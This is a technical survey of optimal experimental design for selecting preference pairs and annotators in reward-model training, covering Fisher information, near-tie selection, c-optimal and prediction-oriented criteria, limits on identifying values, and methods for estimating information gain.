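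The approximation is accurate only when the observer's uncertainty about the reward difference is small. If both weights have a prior mean of zero, the exact gain from a preference label on the honesty pair is 0.002 bits, the same as the approximation, but on the tact pair it is 0.135 bits instead of 0.16. If the precision on tact is only 0.01, the approximation gives 2.35 bits, which exceeds the one-bit maximum for a preference label, while the exact gain is 0.81 bits.

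### When the best design depends on the answer

With numerical ratings, the best design depends only on the features, so a developer can work it out before collecting any data. With preference labels, it also depends on the weights w. If the honesty weight is 1, a pair that differs by one unit of honesty has a p(1 − p) of 0.197. If the weight is 5, p(1 − p) falls to 0.0066, so the same pair provides about a thirtieth as much information. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one assumed value of the unknown parameters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) cites earlier work on the Bradley-Terry model in which the best set of comparisons changes considerably with the true weights.

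One way round this is to assume that the labeller is indifferent between all replies. Every p is then 0.5 and every pair has the same factor of 0.25, so the designs for numerical ratings still apply unchanged, as *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes. The assumption is odd when the goal is to learn the labeller's preferences, but it is safe enough when all the reward differences are small.

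Another way is to limit how large the reward differences can be and plan for the worst case. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) does this for an agent that learns from comparisons between whole sequences of actions. Its guarantees contain a factor κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). This factor is 9.5 if reward differences are at most 2 points, and about 100 if they can reach 4.6 points. The bound on the agent's total loss grows with √κ, so the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given average loss grows in proportion to κ.

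A developer can also collect labels in rounds, estimate w after each round, and use the estimate to compute p for the next. The early choices are then based on poor estimates, and the developer has to wait for annotators between rounds.

### Near-ties

Common advice is to label pairs whose replies have almost equal rewards. Zhao and Jun (2026) build their method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* on this idea, reasoning that such pairs are the most ambiguous and are therefore informative to label.

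Near-ties are the most informative pairs when all the feature differences have the same length and the observer is equally unsure in every direction, because a pair's Fisher information then depends only on p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. If the observer is more unsure in some directions than in others, a near-tie can easily be less informative than a pair with a clear favourite. Suppose the honesty weight is 2 and the tact weight is 0, and the observer's precision is 1 on honesty and 100 on tact. A pair that differs by one unit of tact is an exact tie and adds 0.002 bits, while a pair that differs by one unit of honesty has a clear favourite and adds 0.07 bits.

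When the size of the feature difference can vary, many pairs are near-ties only because the replies are almost the same. Suppose two replies differ only in honesty, with honesty weight w and reward difference g. Their feature difference is then g/w, and the comparison gives (g/w)² p(1 − p) of information about the weight, where p is the probability that the higher-reward reply is chosen. For a given w, the best pair maximises g² p(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives g(2p − 1) = 2, which holds at g ≈ 2.399 and p ≈ 0.917.

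| Reward difference g | Probability p | p(1 − p) | g² p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Transport researchers reached this result long before anyone applied it to language models. They ask travellers to choose between options such as a cheap, slow journey and a fast, expensive one, and the standard advice was to include plenty of marginal choices. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues (1998) derived the figures of 2.399 and 0.917 for such surveys and tested a design based on them in a study of where motorists park. The design outperformed a conventional one, even though the weights they had assumed were fairly inaccurate. It helps that the curve is fairly flat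 near its peak. Any reward difference between about 1.5 and 3.6 points provides at least three quarters of the maximum information, and the novel pair, at 2.2 points, is close to the best.

The 2.4-point figure applies to learning the size of a weight in one direction, not to learning how a labeller trades one value against another. Suppose honesty and tact both have a weight of 2. If one reply is 0.6 units better on both, it leads by 2.4 points, and the label provides information about the sum of the weights but not the difference between them. If one reply is instead one unit more honest and one unit less tactful, the two tie exactly, and the label provides information only about the difference. If the replies were three units apart on each value, they would still tie, but the label would provide nine times as much information. The near-ties worth labelling are therefore those in which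 large differences cancel. If a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly, as Sun and Shen argue, the overall size of the weights doesn't matter, and these near-ties are the pairs to look for.

Zhao and Jun also aim for correct ranking, and want to predict the winner of every pair in a dataset. They object that the D and G criteria depend on the width of the confidence interval for each reward difference but not on where it lies. An interval settles which reply is better only if it excludes zero, whatever its width. Their design therefore minimises the largest ratio of standard error to reward difference across pairs. To reach the same ratio, a pair with a difference of 0.1 points needs a standard error one-tenth as large as a pair with a difference of 1 point, which takes about 100 times as much information. They prove that the number of labels their method needs is, in its leading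 term, within a constant factor of the minimum. The constant depends on how large the reward differences can be. They have to assume that there are no exact ties, since no amount of data would reveal a winner.

Labeling a pair whose outcome is easy to predict can be more informative than labeling a near-tie. If the honesty weight is 2, two replies that differ by 0.1 units of honesty have scores 0.2 points apart, while two that differ by 1.2 units have scores 2.4 points apart. A label on the second pair provides 44 times as much information about the honesty weight, which is the only quantity needed to predict the first pair. The formula that Zhao and Jun use accounts for this, because the standard error for one pair depends on the labels for all of them, but their shorthand that near-ties are the informative pairs does not.

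### Designs for human feedback

In 2024 three teams adapted these methods to preference data for language models. All three assumed that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, usually those a language model computes just before its final layer, but they handled the unknown p differently.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues presented Dope, a method for annotators who rank a list of K replies, with preference pairs as the case K = 2. A list contributes several feature differences at once, so they extended the equivalence theorem from single vectors to matrices. They then replaced the factors that depend on w with a lower bound and maximised the determinant of what remained. This requires no labels, so a developer can compute the whole design in advance.

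For preference pairs, they prove that the largest squared error in a predicted reward difference falls in proportion to d²/n, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. This rate does not depend on the size of the pool. Under random selection it would if, for example, only one question in 2,000 had a reply with some feature, because annotators would hardly ever see that feature. They also prove that the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs eventually falls exponentially, but more slowly when the replies are closer in reward. They believe their method is near optimal but do not prove a lower bound.

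In a test on 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, Dope with 300 labels matched the best alternative with 1,000. On another dataset, with five replies to each question, it needed 150 rankings to match the best alternative with 500. The labels in both tests came from a simulated annotator whose choices followed the assumed model exactly. The results therefore show how many labels the design saves when its assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about annotators who depart from them.

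Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also dropped the factor p(1 − p) and selected all the pairs in advance. They measure success by simple regret, which is the true reward lost by picking the reply that the learned reward scores highest, on the prompt where this loss is largest. Choosing a good reply over a slightly better one adds little regret, so they argue that comparing two excellent replies with similar features is a poor use of a label. Zhao and Jun criticise such measures because a reward model can score the best reply highest every time and still rank the rest wrongly.

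Scheid and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T labels is at most of the order of d/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no method can beat d/√T in the worst case. However, the constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower one. With d = 100 features, the upper bound drops below 2 points, the largest loss their assumptions permit, only after more than 30 million labels. The theorem therefore suggests that regret will halve when the number of labels quadruples, but it doesn't establish how many labels a developer should buy. They also show that the guarantee requires having the whole pool at the start. If prompts arrive one at a time in an unfavourable order, no selection method can ensure that regret shrinks to zero.

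Dropping p(1 − p) does less harm in these two papers than it might elsewhere, because both assume that the weight vector and each reply's feature vector have length at most one. No reply can then outscore another by more than 2 points, which keeps p(1 − p) between 0.105 and 0.25. If a reward model scores one reply 5 or 6 points above another, p(1 − p) falls below that range, and a design that ignored it could use many labels on comparisons whose outcome is almost certain.

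Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the factor. After each label or batch of labels, their method re-estimates w, recomputes p for the remaining pairs, and picks the pair that would increase the determinant most. They prove that, in the limit of many labels, its estimates become as precise, by the determinant criterion, as those from the D-optimal design for the true weights, even though the developer doesn't know those weights. They also bound the loss in reward of a cautious policy built on the estimates, and this bound shrinks as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

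Their method also chooses an annotator for each pair. Every annotator has a consistency β, which may vary by subject, and prefers the better reply with probability p = σ(βg). The information in a label is proportional to β² p(1 − p), and Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. For a pair with a reward difference of 2 points, the near-tie calculation gives a best β of 1.2, so that βg is 2.4. An annotator with a β of 3 would provide about a fifth as much information, because they would nearly always choose the better reply and so reveal little about how much better it is.

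In a simulation with five features and 1,000 labels, Liu and colleagues compared designs with and without the factor p(1 − p), assigning annotators at random. Including the factor made the determinant of the estimates' covariance 11 times smaller, a gain of about 1.7 bits of information about the weights. The average error in the weights fell much less, from 1.84 to 1.48. Mukherjee and colleagues had tried a more adaptive design of their own and found no benefit for preference pairs, which is consistent with the narrow range of p in their setting.

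Results with real annotators were more mixed. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations that records who rated each reply, selecting annotators helped more than selecting pairs. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 selected comparisons, had each model pick the best of several replies, and looked up the human ratings of its picks. With labels in batches of 50, selecting both pairs and annotators led to an average rating of 69.7, against 68.7 for random selection. Selecting only the pairs, with the factor p(1 − p) included, led to 68.4.

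All three designs aim for accurate weights or an accurate reward model, but users interact with the policy trained on the labels. Han and colleagues extend the analysis to a policy trained with DPO. They suggest generating many replies to each prompt, which is cheap, and paying for labels on only the most useful pairs. Their criterion is the trace of a matrix product that scales each direction of error by how much it would harm the final policy. They prove upper and lower bounds on that harm that depend on the design in the same way. Even a very uncertain weight therefore adds little to the criterion if it hardly affects the policy's replies.

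## Information about values and information about everything else

An example can teach a model a lot without affecting its values. Suppose a training document gives the year villagers built their church, and an observer considers every year from 1001 to 2024 equally likely beforehand. Reading the document removes 10 bits of uncertainty, because there were 1,024 possible years. The label on a preference pair provides at most 1 bit on average. But suppose the pair concerns a user who asks the assistant to write a job reference for an old friend and hide that his last employer fired him for theft. One reply writes the misleading reference and the other declines to mislead. Unlike the year of the church, the label is evidence about whether the labeller puts loyalty or honesty first.

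The same problem arises when all the candidates are preference pairs. If two replies give different years for the church, and an expert picks the right one 99% of the time, the label gives 0.92 bits to an observer who had no idea which was right. If labellers who put honesty first choose the frank reply to the reference request with probability 0.9, and those who put loyalty first choose it with probability 0.1, that label gives 0.53 bits about which value the labellers put first. A developer who ranked pairs by total information would pay for the church label first.

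### Information about a chosen quantity

Let θ include everything the observer is unsure about, and let v = g(θ) be the part that concerns values, such as which of the two comes first. The expected information gain about v from a label y is

I(v; y) = H(v) − H(v | y).

Since v is a function of θ, the chain rule splits the total gain into two parts:

I(θ; y) = I(v; y) + I(θ; y | v).

The second term is the information the label gives about everything else. For the church pair, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.92 bits. Rainforth and colleagues point out that an observer can define an information gain for almost any quantity, provided they can simulate that quantity and the label together. The remaining unknowns are then nuisance parameters, which have to be in the model but aren't what anyone is trying to learn.

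Nuisance parameters can make a pair about values much less useful. Suppose the frank reply is also the shorter one, and half of all labellers ignore values and choose the shorter reply 90% of the time. The observer wants to know which value a labeller holds, whether or not the labeller acts on it. The reference pair's label then provides 0.41 bits in total, but only 0.15 are about honesty and loyalty, and the other 0.26 are about whether the labeller chooses by length.

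### Aiming at one direction

In a linear reward model, a developer can express a question about values as a list of coefficients c and ask for the value of c · w. If the features are honesty, loyalty and layout, then c = (1, −1, 0) asks how much more weight honesty has than loyalty. A c-optimal design minimises

cᵀF⁻¹c,

where F is the Fisher information. As *A geometric characterization of c-optimal designs for heteroscedastic regression* (2009) explains, this quantity is approximately proportional to the variance of the estimate of c · w.

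The ranking can differ sharply from the D-optimal one, which depends on the determinant of F. In the table below, the observer starts with a precision of 10 on honesty, 10 on loyalty and 1 on layout, and includes that precision in both criteria. For simplicity, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every pair.

| Pair | Feature difference | Determinant multiplied by | Variance of honesty minus loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
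| No label | | 1 | 0.200 |
| Layout | (0, 0, 1) | 1.25 | 0.200 |
| Reference | (1, −1, 0) | 1.05 | 0.190 |
| One reply both more honest and more loyal | (1, 1, 0) | 1.05 | 0.200 |

The layout pair is the best of the three by the determinant, and the other two are equally good. But only the reference pair reduces uncertainty about the trade-off. An observer who always chose the pair with the largest determinant would label 16 layout pairs before any other pair had as large a determinant, and the variance of the trade-off would still be 0.2. Labeling 16 reference pairs instead would reduce it to 0.11.

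A direct question about the trade-off isn't always the best one. Elfving's theorem, which *Deriving the Variance-Minimizing Design for Standard Addition via c-Optimality* (2026) applies to a technique of chemical analysis, gives a geometric way to find c-optimal designs. It uses the smallest convex shape that contains every feature difference and its negative, plotted as points. A line from the origin in the direction c leaves this shape at a point γc, which is a weighted average of some of the plotted points. The optimal design labels the pairs those points come from, and each pair's weight is its share of the labels. The smallest achievable variance is proportional to 1/γ².

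Suppose one pair differs only in honesty, (1, 0), and another only in loyalty, (0, 1). With these two pairs, the shape is a diamond and γ is 0.5, so the variance is proportional to 4. Adding a sharp dilemma at (0.8, −0.8) raises γ to 0.8 and lowers that factor from 4 to 1.56, and all the labels go to the dilemma. If the added dilemma is instead a mild one at (0.4, −0.4), it lies inside the diamond and gets no labels, because asking about honesty and loyalty separately reveals more about the trade-off than asking people to choose between them in that dilemma.

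The question can also be nonlinear. *A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation* (2011) includes the example of a treatment whose effect rises and then falls with the dose, where the goal is a design that best locates the peak. The peak is a ratio of parameters, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation around the current estimate and takes c from that approximation. A developer could do the same for the ratio of the honesty weight to the loyalty weight, though the best design would then depend on the estimate.

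### Aiming at predictions

A large model has no labelled feature for honesty, so a developer may be unable to write down c. It is easier to collect prompts on which honesty conflicts with something else. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, measure how much a candidate's label would reveal about the labels of such target cases. They call this the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). For a candidate x with label y, and a target x\* with label y\* drawn from a chosen distribution,

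EPIG(x) = E over x\* of [H(y\*) − H(y\* | y)].

The idea is older than the name. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to a measure that David MacKay introduced in 1992.

If the target is a request to help cover up a colleague's padded expenses, and labellers choose the frank reply with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.1, the labels for the reference pair and the expenses pair agree 82% of the time. Each label alone is equally likely to go either way, so EPIG is 1 − H(0.82) = 0.32 bits. This is less than the 0.53 bits the reference label gives about the labeller's values, because the target label is noisy too. The church pair has an EPIG of zero, so EPIG ranks the reference pair above it, the reverse of the ranking by total information.

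In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a single target, EPIG ranks candidates exactly as c-optimality does when c is the target's feature difference. But EPIG does not require a linear model or explicit parameters. *When, Where, How* (2026) computes it for a frozen model for tabular data by adding the candidate to the model's input with each possible label and checking how the target prediction changes. The gain is zero exactly when no possible label would change that prediction, so by this standard an example provides no information about values if no label it could receive would change any prediction about the target dilemmas.

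Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example of how information about a model's parameters can differ from information about its predictions. They model an unknown curve whose values at distant points are almost unrelated, and they want to predict it between 0 and 1. They take M measurements at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². Each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the curve. As M increases, the total information about the curve grows without limit, while the information about the interval from 0 to 1 falls toward zero.

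The experiments used small classification problems, not language models. On a synthetic problem with 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, choosing points by information about the parameters did far worse than choosing at random. Its results worsened as the pool grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure points. Another test involved telling handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. With 300 labels, choosing points by EPIG had a much larger advantage over choosing by parameter information on this pool than on one in which every digit mattered. A pool of user prompts has a similar structure if few of them raise a conflict of values.

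EPIG depends heavily on the target distribution. If only 1 in 100 target prompts is a dilemma like the expenses request, the reference pair's score drops from 0.32 bits to 0.003. A pair about layout, with equally noisy labels, would score 0.32 bits if layout decided the other 99. Ordinary user traffic is therefore a poor target for learning about values that matter in rare situations. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG still did well when they used the unlabelled pool as the target, but they measured accuracy on the task overall, not on rare cases within it.

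### When only the order of replies matters

Zhao and Jun criticise D- and G-optimal designs because they are based only on how wide a confidence interval is, not on whether it excludes zero. If developers need a reward model only to predict which of two replies people prefer, as Zhao and Jun assume, these designs can waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear.

For example, suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 1 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule that labels the pair with the widest interval would choose the first, although the data already show which of its two options has the higher reward. Zhao and Jun's practical rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of the interval. This gives scores of −2 and 0.3, so the rule chooses the second pair.

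In symbols, their theoretical design minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |w · z|,

where z is a pair's feature difference and H is the Fisher information per label. If ρ\* is the square of this minimum, the number of labels that their method needs to get every winner right with high probability grows in proportion to ρ\*, apart from logarithmic factors and the cost of a first round of estimates. They also prove that any method with the same reliability needs a number of labels proportional to at least 8κρ\*, where κ is the smallest p(1 − p) that the limit on reward differences allows. The factor 8κ is 0.84 if differences never exceed 2 points, but only 0.08 if they can reach 4.6, so the result says less about how close to optimal the method is when some pairs are very lopsided.

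The savings can be large when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. Zhao and Jun analyse d pairs that each depend on a separate weight, with one small weight ε and the rest equal to 1. Labelling the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps dividing labels among all the pairs until the hardest is settled. Their practical rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, before constants and logarithms.

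They trained a linear reward on features from a frozen two-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives, which included random selection and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. They also used the rewards to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Judged by two larger reward models, their picks were better on average than those of every alternative. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

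In a test on 100 synthetic pairs, a rule that always labelled the pair nearest to a tie settled far fewer pairs than the other methods, even after 20,000 labels. Forty of the pairs were close, and they all shared one direction apart from the one that determined the winner. The rule concentrated on these pairs and learned little about other directions.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that only the winner of each comparison matters. Reinforcement learning uses the size of a reward difference as well as its sign. If the penalty for diverging from the starting model has strength β, the best policy multiplies that model's odds of one reply over another by e^(g/β), where g is the reward difference. With β at 1, a difference of 0.2 points raises the odds by 22%, and a difference of 2 points makes them 7.4 times as high. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly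 and still make the assistant favor one value much too strongly.

The size of rewards also matters when an action has uncertain results. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. Deleting the user's photos has a reward of 0, asking first has a reward of 1, and freeing the space without a mistake has a reward of either 1.5 or 10. The three outcomes rank the same either way. But if acting without asking frees the space half the time and deletes the photos the other half, its average reward is 0.75 or 5. The agent should therefore ask first if the highest reward is 1.5, and act without asking if it is 10.

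Identifying every winner correctly also takes the most labels on the closest pairs, where Scheid and colleagues argue that a mistake matters little. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Some facts about a labeller's values remain unknown however many comparisons a developer collects. The simplest is a constant added to every reward, which can be written as the weight b on an extra feature that equals 1 for every reply. The feature cancels in every comparison, so z has a zero in that position, and the row and column for b in the Fisher information F contain only zeros. If u is the direction that changes b alone, then uᵀFu = 0. *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming* (2009) gives the general condition that an unbiased linear estimate of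 c · w exists only if c lies in the span of what the experiment measures. Estimating b requires c = u, which is never in that span because every z has a zero in the position for b.

A poor choice of pairs can also yield zero information. Reference pairs alone, for example, provide none about the sum of the honesty and loyalty weights, so the developer also needs a pair in which one reply is better on both. Zhao and Jun show that moving the weights along an unmeasured direction can reverse the winner of an unlabelled pair without changing the probability of any label the developer has collected.

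In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call adding a constant to the reward unproblematic because it does not change which behaviour is best. But the constant matters to a developer who wants to know whether the better of two replies is acceptable. Ratings on a fixed scale would provide this information, as would comparing replies with silence, if the developer assumed that silence had the same reward on every prompt.

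Rewards for sequences of actions can be more ambiguous. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions each kind of data can't distinguish. One such family comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a task and γ is the discount on later rewards.

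Suppose an assistant reads a manuscript and then sends comments on it. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 once the assistant has read the manuscript and 0 otherwise. Shaping adds 0.9 to the reward for reading and subtracts 1 from the reward for sending. After discounting, the subtraction is also worth 0.9, so the total doesn't change. We therefore can't tell whether the labeller values reading for its own sake from comparisons of complete sequences with the same starting point, but we can from comparisons of partial sequences, because a sequence that stops after reading keeps the 0.9.

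Demonstrations also leave the rewards of individual outcomes ambiguous. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so both explain the same choices. If the second outcome became 90% likely, the averages would be 1 and −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of actions change, a reward learned from such data can be almost unconstrained for the actions whose effects changed. Comparing the outcomes directly would distinguish the two explanations, and demonstrations from environments with different probabilities could too. The ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy for the original environment.

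Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of labels that favour the better reply also reveals the size of the reward gap g. Inferring the gap requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form. It also requires knowing the labeller's consistency β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability σ(βg) unchanged.

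Reversing the signs of both β and the rewards also leaves the label probabilities unchanged. A labeller who likes honesty and usually chooses the option they prefer produces the same labels as one who dislikes honesty and usually chooses the option they don't prefer. Fisher information does not reveal this ambiguity because it measures only how well data distinguish a set of weights from nearby ones. The expected information gain about which explanation is correct is zero for every pair.

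Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem by describing a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not necessarily help. In the worst case, an agent that acts on its best guess about the reward may lose at least half as much as the most harmful policy would.

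Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and some absurd ones contain hardly anything more. Two examples are that a person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and that they want nothing and follow a fixed rule. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is longer than either. Reversing the signs in that account adds very little length, so an explanation with the opposite values is about as simple.

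They conclude that learning values requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation alone cannot provide. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model also makes a normative assumption, that labellers choose the better reply more often than the worse one.

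With such assumptions, a developer can design questions that separate values from mistakes. Suppose a labeller keeps choosing the reply that praises the unready novel. The labeller may put comfort first, or may put honesty first but have missed that the middle third repeats itself. If the chance of choosing the flattering reply is 90% in both cases, more labels of the same kind provide no information about which is true. Adding a note that lists the repeated passages might leave that chance at 90% for a labeller who puts comfort first and reduce it to 10% for one who puts honesty first. The next label would then provide 0.53 bits, provided the developer is right that people judge better when they know about the repetition.

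## Estimating information gain in large models, and whether it beats random choice

The gains calculated so far came from two or three hypotheses about a labeller, or from a linear reward with a few weights. A reward model built on a language model has billions of parameters. One forward pass gives the probability of a label under one setting of those parameters, but calculating the expected information gain requires averaging over all possible settings, weighted by their posterior probability given the labels collected so far. Training finds one setting that fits those labels, and nobody can list the others. Every practical method therefore approximates the posterior, for example with a small sample of models or a Gaussian distribution, which introduces some error.

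### Nested Monte Carlo

The general-purpose estimator, nested Monte Carlo, requires only the ability to draw hypotheses from the observer's current beliefs and compute the probability of a label under each. To score a pair, the observer draws a hypothesis θ₀, simulates a label y from it, and computes log₂ p(y | θ₀). The observer then draws M fresh hypotheses, averages p(y | θ) over them to estimate p(y), and subtracts log₂ of that average. The estimate is the mean of N such results and takes about N × M evaluations of p(y | θ).

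The inner average is an unbiased estimate of p(y), but its logarithm is a biased estimate of log p(y), as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains. The logarithm is too low on average, so the estimated gain is too high. The novel pair, with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a true gain of 0.53 bits. The nested estimate averages 1.27 bits when M is 1, which is more than the 1-bit maximum for a two-way label. It averages 0.90 bits when M is 2 and 0.58 bits when M is 10.

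The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M and the random error in proportion to 1/√N. According to *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019), it is best to increase M in proportion to √N, and the typical error then falls as T^(−1/3), where T is the total number of evaluations. The error of an ordinary average falls as T^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as much computation with the nested method and 100 times as much with an ordinary average.

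Preference labels don't need the nesting. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that when an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, the observer can draw a single set of N hypotheses and sum over the outcomes exactly. For a preference pair, the estimate is

H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pₙ),

where pₙ is the probability of reply A under hypothesis n and p̄ is the average of those probabilities. The error falls at the ordinary rate, and the cost is N evaluations instead of N × M. This estimate tends to be too low when N is small, because a few hypotheses may happen to agree. With 10 draws, it averages 0.48 bits for the novel pair.

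Researchers have recently used the same formula to train language models to ask better questions. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), a language model playing Twenty Questions lists things the hidden object might be and estimates how likely each answer is for each one. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a finite list of hypotheses and answers, so it can compute the one-step gain exactly. A developer could ask a language model for a hundred descriptions of what a labeller might value, but the resulting gain would be exact only relative to that list.

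### Upper and lower bounds

Variational methods train a small auxiliary model to approximate a distribution that is too hard to compute. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* describes several. One trains a model q(θ | y) to infer the hypothesis from the label, and averages log₂(q(θ | y) / p(θ)) over simulated cases. This average can't exceed the true gain, and it falls short by the average divergence of the true posterior from q. Another method trains a model q(y) to predict the label and averages log₂(p(y | θ) / q(y)). This average can't be less than the true gain.

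Suppose that for the novel pair, q(θ | y) assigns 80% probability to the hypothesis that the label favours, when the correct posterior is 90%. The lower bound is then 0.48 bits. If q(y) gives one reply a 70% chance of winning when the correct figure is 50%, the upper bound is 0.66 bits. The true value, 0.53 bits, lies between them.

These methods are faster than nested Monte Carlo because each simulated case improves the auxiliary model's estimates for all the others. Their error falls as T^(−1/2), provided the auxiliary model is flexible enough to match the true distribution. Otherwise the estimate converges to a wrong value. A hybrid method removes this bias by using the auxiliary model only to propose hypotheses for a nested estimate, but it requires some of nested Monte Carlo's extra computation. For preference pairs, modeling q(y) requires learning only a single probability, whereas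 modeling q(θ | y) requires learning a distribution over all the reward model's unknown parameters.

Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, derive upper and lower bounds on information gain that need neither nested sampling nor an auxiliary model. Each bound is half the logarithm of a ratio of two determinants, one measuring the total variation in the data and the other the noise, computed from covariance and Fisher information matrices. The bounds equal the true gain when the model is linear and the noise and prior are Gaussian, and they loosen as the data depart from those conditions. The proof assumes data with a smooth probability density, so the bounds might suit numerical ratings but don't apply directly to labels that only name a winner. The researchers tested the bounds on a differential equation, and nobody has yet shown that they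 are tight enough to rank pairs for a reward model.

### The last layer of a reward model

Most reward models end in a linear layer, r = w · φ, where φ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute. Shen and colleagues treat φ as fixed while they choose pairs, so only w is unknown and they can use D-optimal design. The developer runs every candidate reply through the network once to compute the feature difference z for each pair, predicts p with the current model, and looks for the set of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. After labelling, training updates all the layers, and the process repeats with the new features.

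Checking every possible set of 500 pairs from a pool of 20,000 is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They give every candidate a weight of 1, differentiate the determinant with respect to each weight, and pick the pairs with the largest derivatives. Each derivative is proportional to p(1 − p) zᵀF⁻¹z, where F is the Fisher information of the whole pool, so computing them all takes only one matrix inversion. The shortcut does less to keep the batch varied than maximizing the determinant directly would, because two copies of the same pair receive the same score and can both be picked.

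The larger error comes from treating the earlier layers as known. If the current features don't distinguish an honest reply from a tactful one, z is close to zero and the method scores the pair as uninformative. Yet training on a label for that pair might teach the earlier layers to make the distinction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs informative features to begin with.

### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

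An ensemble is a crude sample from the posterior. The developer trains several reward models from different random starting points, treats each as a hypothesis, and puts their predictions into the formula for two-way labels. Training many full language models would take too much compute, so *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) trains small networks called adapters on top of a single frozen language model. The language model has to process each reply only once, so the method could use base models of up to 140 billion parameters on one GPU.

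An epistemic neural network puts the hypotheses in one network and selects among them with an extra input. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Google DeepMind with 100 hypotheses, which added less than 5% to the model's parameters. Each hypothesis is the sum of a shared reward estimate, a small network with fixed random weights, and a small trained network. The trained network learns to compensate for the random one on replies similar to those with labels. It has not been trained to do this on unfamiliar replies, so the hypotheses continue to disagree about them.

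Asghari and colleagues score a pair by the variance V of its predicted label probability across the 100 hypotheses. This variance is only a proxy for information gain. When the disagreement is small, the gain is roughly V / (2 p̄(1 − p̄) ln 2) bits, where p̄ is the mean predicted probability, so the two measures can rank pairs differently. If half the hypotheses give a reply a 45% chance of winning and half give it 55%, the variance is 0.0025 and the gain is 0.007 bits. If they give it 92% and 98% instead, the variance falls to 0.0009 but the gain rises to 0.015 bits.

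Both kinds of ensemble can be overconfident. The hypotheses are trained on the same labels and often share a frozen network, so they may agree because they all make the same error. The estimated gain is then close to zero on the pairs that would correct that error.

### Choosing a batch

Annotators work in parallel, so a developer usually has to pick hundreds of pairs before any labels come back. Adding up individual scores would then give ten copies of the novel pair a total of 5.3 bits, although the observer has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

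The correct score for a batch is the joint gain from all its labels. BatchBALD, one of the methods that Shen and colleagues tested, estimates this gain, but the number of possible label combinations doubles with each added pair. Ten pairs have 1,024 combinations, and 64 pairs have more than 10¹⁹. Melo and colleagues consider even greedy approximations impractical for language models.

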